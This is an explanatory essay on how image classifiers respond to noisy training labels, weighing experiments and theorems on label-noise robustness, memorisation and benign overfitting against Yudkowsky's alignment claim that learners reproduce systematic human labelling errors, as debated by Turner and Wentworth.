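Noisy labels increase the number of clean labels a network needs, even when the network can still reach good accuracy. Rolnick and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with different numbers of clean labels. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one (α = 10), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (α = 50). Including the noisy labels, the training sets had 22,000 and 510,000 examples. With fewer clean labels than required, the network did badly, and well above that number, more data helped little. They found a similar pattern with an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet.

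A rough calculation shows why the number of clean labels should increase with α. Suppose the network could pool all its pictures of a 1 and count their labels. With n clean labels and αn random ones, the label "1" leads "7" by n on average. The random labels make this lead vary from one dataset to another, with a standard deviation of √(αn/5), so

lead in standard deviations = n / √(αn/5) = √(5n/α)

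To keep the lead equally safe, n must grow in proportion to α. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth. If their clean labels were evenly spread over the ten digits, the lead in both cases above is ten standard deviations, far more than would be necessary if the labels only had to be counted. The network presumably needs the extra examples to learn which pictures belong together, since it doesn't start with the 1s already grouped.

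For a single picture at α = 100, the correct label's lead is only 0.2 standard deviations, so the picture's own labels give almost no information about which digit it shows. The network can recover that information only by combining labels across many similar pictures. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) similarly explains the robustness of networks by comparing them with a method that classifies an image by a vote among the most similar training images. When errors are spread at random, wrong labels are unlikely to outvote right ones among any image's neighbours.

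The need for more data when labels are noisy also helps to reconcile these results with a more pessimistic literature. Song and colleagues begin their survey by saying that noisy labels severely degrade the generalisation of deep networks. In experiments that replace correct labels with noisy ones, more noise leaves fewer correct labels. If Rolnick and colleagues had kept MNIST at 60,000 examples in total, α = 100 would have left 594 labels that were certain to be correct, far fewer than the 10,000 that their network needed at α = 50. They concluded that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones, and that clean labels always do better for the same quantity of data.

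### Later attempts to repeat the result

A 2024 blog post, also titled *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, describes an attempt to repeat the original paper's uniform-noise experiment on MNIST at α = 0, 25 and 50. As in the original, accuracy fell with noise, larger networks tended to resist it better, and the best learning rate became smaller. But the accuracies were much lower. At α = 50, most of the blogger's networks were below 60 per cent, while the original ones were in the high 80s, and the convolutional network was already below the 91 per cent that the original reached at α = 100.

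This is weak evidence against the original numbers. The blogger found no published code, had to guess the network sizes and the rule for stopping training, and ran each setting only once. The blogger's own code also has two faults. It does not reset the networks between settings, so each network has already been trained on clean labels when the noisy runs begin, and it returns the last version of a network instead of the best. The first fault might raise accuracy and the second might lower it. The post supports the trends better than it supports any particular percentage.

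Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, tested the same idea in a different way. They replaced labels instead of adding them, and they used artificial data, points on a plane in up to ten partly overlapping clusters, so that they knew the true probabilities. They also derived how much noise an ideal classifier can tolerate. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong and the errors in each class spread evenly over s wrong labels. The right label is the most common as long as

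1 − ε > ε/s, which is the same as ε < s/(s + 1)

With ten classes and uniform noise, s is 9 and the limit is 90 per cent. If every error in a class goes to the same wrong label, s is 1 and the limit is 50 per cent, however many classes there are. Oyen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 100 points per class and repeated each run from five random starts. Under both kinds of noise, the network's accuracy held up until about the predicted limit and then fell steeply. At least on simple data, then, the robustness does not require a large fixed number of clean labels.

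The formula also shows how Rolnick and colleagues could add so much noise. They drew their random labels from all ten classes, so the share of wrong labels was 0.9 × α/(1 + α), which is 89.1 per cent at α = 100 and never reaches 90. Adding uniform noise this way could not have made a wrong label the most common one.

### The kind of error in these experiments

Rolnick and colleagues state that their noisy labels can depend on the correct class but not on the image itself. They modelled the noise as random rather than adversarial because, they argue, nobody is usually trying to spoil data collected from the environment. They repeat in their conclusion that the results cover only non-adversarial noise. They also say that anyone using noisy data still needs a test set that experts have checked.

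These experiments do not cover a labeller who always misreads slanted 1s, who is not an adversary but whose errors depend on the image. Pooling similar pictures does not remove such errors, because a slanted 1's closest neighbours are mislabelled too. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* reports that a network trained on MNIST overcame wrong labels on 20 per cent of the images when the errors were spread at random, but its accuracy fell to 80 per cent when they were concentrated in groups of similar images. Real errors may often be concentrated in this way. According to *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, the noise that arises when people build datasets is highly structured, though not adversarial.

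Turner's revised claim, that item 20 is not an *obvious* lethality, fits this evidence better than his original one. He also objected when Wentworth described the same experiments as confirming item 20, because he thought words like "confirm" and "disprove" were too strong. The revised claim requires only that learning from flawed labels does not lead to disaster as directly as item 20 suggests, even if networks fail to filter out some kinds of error. Rolnick and colleagues give it some support for errors that are independent of the image. In the OpenAI study that Turner also cited, a weaker model produced the labels, so the errors depended on the input.

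## The view that the experiment does not test the prediction

John Wentworth thinks Turner's argument fails because it wrongly assumes that item 20 predicts falling accuracy. He replies that a classifier learns how often each label goes with each kind of picture. In the toy task where a fifth of the 1s carry the label "7", a network that has learned the labellers' errors perfectly still gives "1" as its top answer for a picture of a 1, so a test that counts only top answers does not detect that the network has learned the errors.

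On this account, accuracy should barely change as errors become more common, until a wrong label is about as common as the right one. Accuracy should then drop to about 50 per cent, and to almost zero once the wrong label is more common. Wentworth thought the published charts roughly matched this pattern. He concluded that Rolnick and colleagues had mostly measured a consequence of reporting top answers, which does not show whether networks copy errors.

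### What a perfect copy of the noise would score

Take the MNIST experiment with uniform noise at α = 20, where the average picture has three right labels out of 21 and two for each wrong digit:

P(right label) = 3/21 = 1/7, or 14.3%

P(each wrong label) = 2/21, or 9.5%

A network is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the real frequencies. A network calibrated to these labels gives the right digit a probability of 14.3 per cent and each of the others 9.5 per cent. Under top-1 prediction, it classifies almost every digit correctly and fails only on those that are hard to read. Under sampled prediction, the same network is right 14.3 per cent of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise, assuming clear digits.

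| Noisy labels per clean label (α) | Share of the right label, and sampled accuracy | Share of each wrong label | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 55% | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 8.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 100% |

Turner expected a learner that copies errors to get worse as the errors become more common. It does get worse, and quickly, when its predictions are sampled. Adding one random label for every clean label lowers its accuracy to 55 per cent.

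Programs that sample from language models usually allow settings between the two extremes through a *temperature*, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. A low temperature increases the lead of the most probable answer. At α = 20 the right digit is 1.5 times as probable as any wrong one, and a temperature of t changes this ratio to 1.5^(1/t). Sampled accuracy is 14.3 per cent at a temperature of 1, 20 per cent at 0.5, 86.5 per cent at 0.1 and 99.7 per cent at 0.05. So the temperature, which somebody chooses after training, strongly affects how much of the noise appears in the answers.

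The loss function also gives a reason to expect the network to copy the noise. With the logarithmic loss, a calibrated network has an average loss of 3.309 bits per label at α = 20. A network that ignores the picture and gives every digit 10 per cent has a loss of 3.322 bits, hardly more. But a network that had filtered out the noise and gave the true digit 99 per cent would have a loss of 8.4 bits, because six in seven labels are wrong. If training succeeds, any filtering happens in the last step, when the program picks the largest of ten nearly equal probabilities. Rolnick and colleagues reported how often the top answer was right, which does not show how closely their networks' probabilities matched the noise.

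Their experiment with skewed errors fits this account fairly well. Accuracy held until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. When the two labels are equally common, a network that picks between them by chance should be right half the time, which is about the accuracy Wentworth saw on the chart. The experiment stopped at that point, so it did not test his prediction that accuracy falls to nearly zero once a wrong label outnumbers the right one.

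### Which inputs an ideal learner gets wrong

The same reasoning gives a general condition. As before, let P(j | x) be the chance that the labellers give picture x the label j. A learner with unlimited data and the logarithmic loss ends up with exactly these probabilities, and its top-1 answer is the label with the largest of them. It therefore errs on exactly those inputs whose most probable label is wrong:

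top-1 error = share of inputs x for which the largest P(j | x) belongs to a wrong label

sampled error = average over x of [ 1 − P(true label | x) ] = share of labels that are wrong

Sampled error depends only on how many labels are wrong, while top-1 error also depends on which inputs have the wrong labels. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pictures of a 1, and the labellers call 200 of them "7". If those 200 are a random selection, every clear 1 has an 80 per cent chance of being labelled "1", and an ideal learner makes no top-1 errors on new 1s. If they are the 200 slanted 1s, every slanted 1 is labelled "7", so the ideal learner answers "7" for every new slanted 1 and gets 20 per cent of new 1s wrong.

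A third arrangement raises the test error more with the same number of labelling errors. Suppose 392 of the 1s have a thick stroke and the labellers call 51 per cent of those "7".

| Which 1s carry the label "7" | Wrong labels | Top-1 error on new 1s | Sampled error on new 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 200 | 0% | 20% |
| All 200 slanted ones | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| 51% of the 392 thick ones | 200 | 39% | 20% |

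In the last row, just over half the thick 1s are labelled wrongly, which is enough to make the learner misclassify all of them. This is nearly the worst possible case. A wrong label can be the most common one for an input only if at least half the labels for that input are wrong, so an ideal learner's top-1 error can't exceed twice the share of wrong labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, that error could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent.

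### How often and where

Turner and Wentworth interpret "compactly describable" differently. Turner's example of a short description was the rate at which labellers make mistakes. Wentworth took item 20 to say that there will be predictable *cases* in which the label people most often give is wrong. Describing the errors in his sense means identifying those cases.

Let ρ(x) be the probability that a given picture x of a 1 is labelled "7". The overall rate of mislabelling is the average of ρ(x) over all the 1s, which is 0.2 in every row of the table above. Top-1 error depends instead on the share of 1s for which ρ(x) is above one half. When the errors are random, ρ(x) is 0.2 for every 1, so that share is zero. When the errors fall on the slanted 1s, ρ(x) is 1 for a fifth of the 1s and 0 for the rest, so the share is one fifth.

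The wording of item 20 favours Wentworth's reading. Yudkowsky writes of "errors that are not random", and says that the best explanation of human answers predicts the higher scores that people would give to "human-error-producing cases". A labeller who flips one label in five at random makes errors that no particular picture produces. Turner's reading is understandable, because the phrase "compactly describable" does not on its own rule out random errors, but the rest of the sentence seems to exclude them.

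Another commenter in the thread illustrated the difference with playing cards. Deck A contains only cards marked 0, and deck B only cards marked 1. Someone swaps cards until a third of each deck comes from the other. If the swapped cards are shuffled in, the best guess for deck A is always 0, and a predictor that learns this will score 100 per cent on the original decks. If the cards in deck A instead repeat in the order 0, 0, 1, the best predictor learns to answer 1 for every third card, and it gets a third of the original deck wrong. (The commenter's sequence had the proportions reversed.) The decks have the same composition in both cases, but in the second the predictor can use a card's position to tell whether it was swapped.

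Class-dependent noise, which Rolnick and colleagues used, lies between these cases. A network can recognise a picture of a 1, so the rule "1s often become 7s" applies to a group of inputs that the network can identify. But that group is the whole class, and as long as fewer than half of its members are mislabelled, the right label remains the most common one throughout the group. Turner is correct that Rolnick and colleagues' skewed noise had a pattern and that the networks' top answers did not repeat it, but on Wentworth's reading, item 20 did not predict that they would.

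### Theorems on noise tolerance

The mathematics behind this reply predates the dispute, and Rolnick and colleagues cite two standard treatments of it from 2013. In *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry call a learning method noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives a classifier as accurate as training on clean labels would, when both are scored against the true labels. They show that a method that minimises the number of disagreements with its training labels is noise-tolerant when the noise is uniform.

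The reason takes one line of algebra. Let τ be the share of wrong labels, spread evenly over the c − 1 wrong classes. A correct answer disagrees with the noisy label with probability τ. A wrong answer disagrees with it unless the noise happens to have produced that same wrong label, so with probability 1 − τ/(c − 1). Averaging over all inputs gives

error against noisy labels = τ + [ 1 − cτ/(c − 1) ] × error against true labels

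As long as τ is below (c − 1)/c, the term in square brackets is positive, and ranking classifiers by their noisy error gives the same order as ranking them by their true error. In the MNIST experiment at α = 20, τ is 6/7 and this term equals 1/21. A network that classifies every digit correctly disagrees with 85.7 per cent of the noisy labels, and one that guesses at random disagrees with 90 per cent. The perfect network still has the lower noisy error, but only by 4.3 percentage points.

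Manwani and Sastry also let the chance of a labelling error depend on the input. Suppose there are two classes and picture x gets the wrong label with probability η(x). The correct answer then disagrees with the label with probability η(x) and the wrong answer with probability 1 − η(x), so the correct answer is the better choice only if η(x) is below one half. If η(x) is below one half for every picture, and some available classifier gets every picture right, then minimising disagreements with the labels finds a classifier that is right everywhere, however irregularly η(x) varies. The slanted 1s violate this condition because their η(x) is 1.

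Their result applies to a loss that counts disagreements, and they found that most other losses lack the same tolerance. Networks train on the logarithmic loss, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. The same conclusion holds for a network flexible enough to match the label probabilities at every input, because it then gives the right class the highest probability wherever the right label is the most probable one. A network too small to do this has to trade off its fit at some inputs against its fit at others, and noise can change that trade-off.

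Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, treat two classes with a different flip rate for each. Suppose that 1s become 7s at rate a, that 7s become 1s at rate b, and that p is the probability that an ambiguous picture really shows a 1. Then

P( label "1" | x ) = b + (1 − a − b) × p

With a = 0.2 and b = 0, a picture that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 gets the label "1" with probability 0.4. The learner answers "1" only when p is above 0.625, so it answers "7" for pictures with p between 0.5 and 0.625, which are more likely to be 1s. Class-dependent noise can therefore raise the test error somewhat under top-1 prediction, even when the right label has a clear majority on every unambiguous picture.

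Someone who knows the two rates can correct for this by accepting "1" whenever the network gives it a probability above 0.4. This correction works as long as a + b is below 1, because a 1 is then still labelled "1" more often than a 7 is. It can work even when most 1s are mislabelled; at a = 0.6, for example, the cut-off moves to 0.2. No cut-off corrects the errors on slanted 1s, because a network that has learned to label them "7" is as sure of "7" for a slanted 1 as for a real 7. To correct those errors, someone has to know what the mislabelled 1s look like, not just that they make up a fifth of the 1s.

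### The fall in accuracy on ImageNet

One commenter in the thread called Wentworth's prediction reasonable but wrong, citing the ImageNet experiment, in which accuracy fell steadily as α rose from 0 to 5. If only the most probable label matters, accuracy should not have changed. Top-5 accuracy in particular should have stayed the same, since uniform noise does not change an ideal learner's full ranking of the classes.

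The reply wrongly says that a strict majority of the labels are right at every α, which stops being true at about α = 1. But the objection does not depend on a majority, and the correct figures make it stronger. With m classes, the right label is 1 + m/α times as common as any particular wrong one, or about 200 times as common on ImageNet at α = 5. An 18-layer residual network trained on clean ImageNet labels normally has the true class among its five guesses on nearly nine images in ten. Rolnick and colleagues got 70 per cent even though the right label was always far more common than any particular wrong one.

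Another commenter suggested that the network might have had too little data to learn to ignore the noise, or that training on noisy labels might be slower. The commenter also asked whether adding noise had reduced the number of clean labels, which it had not. The suggestion of too little data fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that networks needed more clean labels as noise increased. They also found that networks with enough data reached similar accuracy at every noise level. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, compared with 6,000 for MNIST.

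A shortage of labels may not be the whole explanation, however. At α = 5 each ImageNet picture appears with one clean label and five random ones, which narrow its class from 1,000 possibilities to about six. That is far more information than in the MNIST experiment at α = 100, where a picture's own labels hardly favour any digit. The second suggestion, slow progress, may therefore matter more. A batch of 128 ImageNet examples at α = 5 has only about 21 clean labels, and the other 107 push the network towards classes picked at random. When Rolnick and colleagues removed this random variation by simulating an infinite batch, accuracy stopped falling, but they ran that check on MNIST, not on ImageNet.

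The objection shows that the most-probable-label condition does not fully account for the errors of real networks. The condition covers only the errors that remain with unlimited data and training, and a real network makes others. But the objection does little to help Turner, because his argument began from the claim that test error does not rise meaningfully with noise, and here it rises. The rise does not support item 20 either, because uniform noise contains no habit for the network to learn.

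### Evidence that both sides expect

Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about a more basic question, which was how to learn from experiments. Turner asked what someone who believed item 20 should have expected to see. This is a sensible practice, because people who already know a result can usually reconcile it with their views. Wentworth replied that in a field nobody understands well, such expectations are mostly about the wrong thing.

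He had made this case in his 2022 essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. The essay opens with his time as a data scientist at a start-up, where he and his colleagues tested changes to a sign-up page. They thought they were learning which screens and buttons users liked. Much later he found that slow servers were driving away more users than any design choice. Some of the changes had helped only because they put an extra screen before the slow step, which hid the delay. He admits that he invented the exact figures in this story. He concludes that most experiments measure something other than what the experimenter intended. He adds that when people understand a system well enough to be sure what an experiment measures, they can usually predict the result too, in which case the experiment teaches them nothing.

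The likelihood ratio behind Turner's Bayesian update makes the last point exact. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and thinks that accuracy would hold with probability 0.95 if item 20 were false. How the experiment should change this reader's opinion depends almost entirely on the probability of the same result if item 20 were true. These figures are invented to show the size of the effect.

| What the reader takes item 20 to be about | P(accuracy holds) if item 20 is true | Ratio | Belief in item 20 afterwards |
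|---|---|---|---|
| Any error that is frequent enough | 0.20 | 0.21 | 17% |
| Errors on recognisable inputs only | 0.93 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 30% chance of the first, 70% of the second | 0.71 | 0.75 | 43% |

The first row is Turner's "easy Bayes update", and the second is Wentworth's claim that the experiment should not change anyone's view very much. Turner and Wentworth both apply the rule correctly, and neither disputes the data. They disagree about what item 20 predicts for random errors, and more data from the same experiment could not settle that.

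The last row describes a reader who isn't sure which meaning Yudkowsky intended. This reader's belief in item 20 falls modestly, from 50 to 43 per cent. But the probability of the first meaning, given that item 20 is true, falls from 30 per cent to about 8. For this reader, the experiment is good evidence against the first meaning, and most of the lost belief was in that meaning.

The reader in the second row could have known beforehand that the result would change their belief little, because a result that someone is nearly certain to see can't change their mind much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their confidence in a claim will later double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will grow tenfold. This follows from the rule that present confidence must equal the average of the levels it may reach later, weighted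 by how likely each is. This reader is 94 per cent sure that accuracy will hold, which would lower their belief from 50 to 49.5 per cent. If accuracy collapses, their belief will rise to 58 per cent. The two changes cancel when weighted by their chances.

The experiments give Wentworth's claim little support for the same reason. He first wrote that they looked like confirmation of item 20, because accuracy collapsed when a wrong label became as common as the right one. But Turner also expected that collapse, and thought that in a sense no learner could avoid it, so the ratio is again close to 1. Wentworth's own hedge, that the experiment is not very relevant either way, is easier to defend.

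### The risk of explaining afterwards

Wentworth guessed that Turner was ignoring the difference between top-1 and sampled prediction because Turner would not have thought of it in advance and feared that using it now would bias him. Wentworth granted that this risk is real. Someone who sees a result they dislike can always look for a reason to raise the number in the table's second column from 0.20 to 0.93, and if they do this every time, they will never have to give up a belief.

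In Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia discusses a program that learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after the coin was moved. She finds this unsurprising given the training. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure, since people will have to predict such failures in powerful systems. Yet Wentworth, who took over Doomimir's part in the comments, defended an explanation made in retrospect. The two positions are compatible, because foresight is needed to design a safe system but not to interpret an old experiment. But it would be unfair to require advance predictions only from the optimists.

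Nobody in this dispute predicted the results in advance. Rolnick and colleagues published them in 2017, five years before Yudkowsky published item 20, and he did not say there what it implied for digit classifiers. Turner's and Wentworth's versions of what item 20 would have predicted are both reconstructions from 2024.

We can still judge whether an explanation is an excuse by checking whether it existed before it was needed and whether it has passed tests it could have failed. The noise-tolerance theorems date from 2013, so the most-probable-label condition was not devised to defend item 20. The condition also passed a test in the experiments of Oyen and colleagues, whose networks lost accuracy at about the noise levels it implies. It did less well on ImageNet, and its defenders had to add a second explanation, about data and training, after seeing the chart. That explanation needs its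 own test. If it is right, adding enough correctly labelled pictures or using much larger batches should bring ImageNet accuracy at α = 5 back close to its level without noise.

Wentworth's general distrust of experiments also weakens evidence for item 20 as much as evidence against it. His remedy in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* is to measure many things at once, so that the experimenter might notice an unexpected cause. He borrows Richard Feynman's example of an experimenter whose rats kept finding the right door in a corridor of identical doors. The experimenter repainted the doors, masked the smell of food and covered the corridor, but the rats kept finding the door until he laid the corridor on sand, because they had been going by the sound of the floor. One reader of the essay objected that measuring more things also produces more coincidences. That is true,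 and it is a reason to decide beforehand how to interpret each measurement.

The extra measurements would take little work for a digit classifier. An experimenter could record the network's probabilities as well as its top answers. At α = 20, a network that had copied the noise would give the right digit a probability of about 14 per cent, and one that had filtered it out would give a much higher probability. The experimenter could also increase the skew past the tie, where Wentworth expects accuracy near zero. Neither change would test item 20 as he reads it, because the errors would still be spread at random within each class. To test it, most labels would have to be wrong on some group of inputs that the network can recognise, such as the slanted 1s. His reading then implies a top-1 error close to the group's share of the test set, and a network that filters out its labellers' mistakes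 would have a lower error.

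## Whether networks that can memorise repeat the errors on new inputs

Wentworth's calculation assumes that a network learns how often each label occurs, but an overparameterised network can reach a lower training loss by memorising individual labels. In the toy task, a calibrated network has an average loss of 0.72 bits on each 1, while a network that has memorised which 1s are labelled "7" has almost no loss. With long enough training, the network will tend to stop matching frequencies and start reproducing individual labels. Its prediction for a new 1 then depends on how far each memorised exception affects its predictions for similar pictures.

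### Fitting labels that carry no information

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 images, reproduced all the random labels but got only 9.78 per cent of the test images right, no better than guessing. With the true labels, it also fitted the whole training set but got 86 to 89 per cent of the test images right. Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the training settings for random labels, and training took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

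These results rule out the explanation that networks generalise well because they can learn only simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a network limited to simple functions would have had high training error on the random labels, and concludes that the class of functions the network can learn is not simple, although the network generalises well from real labels. Any simplicity bias must therefore be a preference among the many functions that fit the data.

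Zhang and colleagues also ran tests with only some of the labels corrupted, giving each image a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every p, and their test error climbed steadily to 90 per cent as p approached 1. By Wentworth's calculation, however, a calibrated network's top answers would stay nearly as good as with clean labels for almost any p below 1.

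Rolnick and colleagues found much less damage from uniform noise. The repeated images in their main experiments made memorising impossible, but accuracy also held up when they tested without repetition, so the opportunity to memorise can't explain the whole difference. Training time may explain some of the rest.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tracked networks during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after randomising between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise. The researchers also counted the held-out images where an alteration too small for a person to notice could change the network's answer. This count rose greatly while the networks were fitting the noise, which suggests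 that the boundaries between classes were becoming more complex.

The pushes on the network's scores, described earlier, help to explain this order. Take a hundred similar 1s, of which 80 carry the label "1" and 20 the label "7". An untrained network gives "1" a probability of 0.1, and its features respond to all hundred pictures in much the same way. The total push on the score for "1" is

at the start: 80 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = 70

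when the probability of "1" reaches 0.8: 80 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.8 = 0

The network quickly learns what the pictures have in common, and this part of the learning stops when the network's predicted probabilities match the proportions of the labels. Training on each mislabelled picture still raises the predicted probability of "7", while training on the others raises that of "1". The network can fit both sets of labels only by memorising individual pictures. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, gives a similar explanation of why networks learn shared features before they memorise.

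Early stopping therefore helps by leaving the network near the point where its probabilities match the proportions of the labels and its top answer is still right. It does not protect against a systematic error like the one with slanted 1s, because those labels are all wrong in the same way.

### Errors that return at the training rate

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, examined which images a fully trained network misclassifies. They labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images "animal" or "object", then changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 30 per cent. Cats are a tenth of the images, so 3 per cent of all labels were wrong. They trained a large residual network until it reproduced every training label, and recorded only its top answer for each new image.

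The network classified roughly 30 per cent of the new cats as objects and handled the other kinds of animal and object almost normally. This is surprising because 70 per cent of the training cats had the correct label, so a calibrated network would have classified every clear cat as an animal. It is also surprising that the network confined the errors to cats, because the labels did not identify which animals were cats. The label noise was input-dependent relative to the task's two classes, because it affected only animals with a certain appearance.

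Nakkiran and Bansal also tested class-dependent noise, using the original ten classes. They relabelled images of one class as another with probability p, varying p from 0 to 1. The fraction of new images from that class that the network misclassified stayed close to p throughout, without the sudden jump at one half that Wentworth's calculation implies. In another test, images in each class kept the right label 50 per cent of the time, got one wrong label 30 per cent of the time and got another 20 per cent of the time. The right label was again the most common, but the network's answers on new images had nearly the same proportions as the training labels, so about half of them were wrong.

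Nakkiran and Bansal propose a general rule. Let L be a way of dividing inputs into groups, such as cats, dogs and ships. They call L *distinguishable* if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of examples labelled with their groups, puts all but a small share ε of new inputs in the right group. For a network f that interpolates its labels ỹ, their conjecture is that

P( f(x) = j and L(x) = g ) ≈ P( ỹ = j and L(x) = g ), for every label j and group g

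where the two sets of probabilities differ by at most about ε in total. If slant is distinguishable and labellers call every slanted 1 a "7", the network should do the same with nearly all new slanted 1s. If they mislabel a fifth of all 1s at random, it should get about a fifth of new 1s wrong, though not for any reason that a person could see in the pictures.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for a much simpler learner, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. The nearest training example to a new cat is usually another cat, and 30 per cent of the training cats are labelled "object", so about 30 per cent of new cats get that label. The proof also requires that the nearest example be typical of the data as a whole. They suspect that interpolating networks are local in a similar way, but they have not proved it.

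Networks do not always repeat labelling errors on new inputs. A plain network without convolutions did not clearly repeat them, which fits the conjecture because it could not reliably tell the ten classes apart even with clean labels. Early stopping also weakened the effect. Early in training, the network had not fitted the wrong labels on the training images, and it made fewer of the same errors on new images. As training continued, it reproduced more of the wrong labels on the training images and made more of the same errors on new ones.

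When Nakkiran and Bansal took the most common answer from a group of interpolating networks, the error rate also fell towards that of the best possible classifier. If fifteen networks each had an independent 30 per cent chance of misclassifying a given cat, their majority answer would be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. A single network behaves more like one random draw from the labels, even when it gives only its top answer.

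These findings contradict Turner, because test error in interpolating networks rises roughly in proportion to the labelling mistakes. They also contradict Wentworth, because errors that affect a minority of a class still show up in top-1 predictions. Item 20's prediction that networks will repeat their labellers' errors holds up better than either man's account of the experiments suggested.

The evidence supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than his reasoning. An ideal learner that chooses the shortest description would make no top-1 errors when a random 30 per cent of cats have the wrong label, and the experiments of Zhang and colleagues show that uniform noise, which is not systematic, also makes networks perform worse. Networks repeat the errors on new inputs because memorised exceptions affect similar inputs, whether or not a short rule describes where the exceptions are. The cat experiment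 does support one part of his argument, that a network can find the group of inputs its labellers mislabel without anyone identifying it.

### When memorising does little harm

Theorists have found conditions under which a learner can fit every wrong label and still predict almost as well as possible, which is called *benign overfitting*. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett and colleagues study a learner that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the learner uses the set with the smallest weights.

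Whether this is benign depends on how the inputs vary. One can describe their variation as a list of independent directions with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The *effective rank* of the directions after the first k is

R_k = ( Σ λ_i )² / Σ λ_i², with both sums over i greater than k

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, R_k is the number of those directions. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives two key conditions for benign overfitting with n examples. For some choice of k, both k/n and n/R_k must shrink towards zero as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues add that the sum of the small variances should be small compared with n.

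Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples whose inputs vary widely along ten directions and slightly along a million others, with a variance of 0.00001 each. Then k/n, the ratio of strong directions to examples, is 1 per cent, n/R_k, the ratio of examples to weak directions, is 0.1 per cent, and the small variances add up to 10. The learner can use the strong directions for the real pattern and fit the noise with tiny adjustments along the weak ones. A new input has a different mixture of the weak directions, so the adjustments nearly cancel and the prediction hardly changes.

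Ordinary image data may not meet these conditions. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that most proofs of benign overfitting assume more input dimensions than examples. MNIST, for example, has far more training images than pixels per image. Mallinar and colleagues instead keep the dimension fixed, let the number of examples grow without limit, and classify learners by the error that remains. A benign learner reaches the lowest possible error, a catastrophic one does no better than guessing (an error of 1 − 1/K with K equally common classes), and a *tempered* one falls in between.

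Their main theorem concerns kernel regression, which also describes certain infinitely wide networks after very long training. The learner predicts a number, the noise has variance σ², and the λ_i are now the variances of the method's features. The derivation relies on approximations from physics, which their simulations support.

| How the variances λ_i decrease | Squared error on new noisy labels, with unlimited data | Kind of overfitting |
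|---|---|---|
| In proportion to 1/(i × log^α i), with α above 1 | σ² | Benign |
| In proportion to 1/i^α, with α above 1 | α × σ² | Tempered |
| At least as fast as 1/i^(log i) | Grows without limit | Catastrophic |

The benign case requires a very slow decrease, and Mallinar and colleagues know of no common kernel that decreases this slowly in a fixed number of dimensions. Wide networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, give α = (d + 1)/d for data with d dimensions. The harm from noise is σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions, so it shrinks as d grows but does not disappear. A fixed penalty on complexity makes the overfitting benign because it stops the learner from fitting the noise exactly.

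Their experiments with real networks are consistent with this. They trained residual networks to fit every training label on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, varying the number of images and the share of labels flipped. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In several such classification tasks, it rose by nearly one percentage point for each percentage point of flipped labels. On a two-class version of MNIST, a network trained for one pass through the data approached zero test error despite the flipped labels, while the same design trained until it fit every label did not. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, a network kept some error if a few labels were wrong.

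The datasets were at most moderate in size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks might overfit benignly on other tasks. Proof that they do would not settle the dispute over item 20, because the paper defines the best possible predictor by the labels that the learner receives. A perfectly benign learner would therefore copy the labellers' habit with slanted 1s in full. The theory describes how a learner can avoid harm from errors that cannot be predicted from its input.

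### Larger networks and the peak in test error

When researchers train larger and larger networks on the same data, test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak comes near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a network can only just fit every training label. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post about experiments by Nakkiran, Bansal and others, reports that the peak is most prominent with added label noise and is small and easy to miss without it.

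*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) shows the effect in five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. As the share of noisy labels rose from 0 to 10 to 20 per cent, the peak in test error became higher and moved towards larger networks. The move makes sense because a network needs more capacity to fit more noisy labels.

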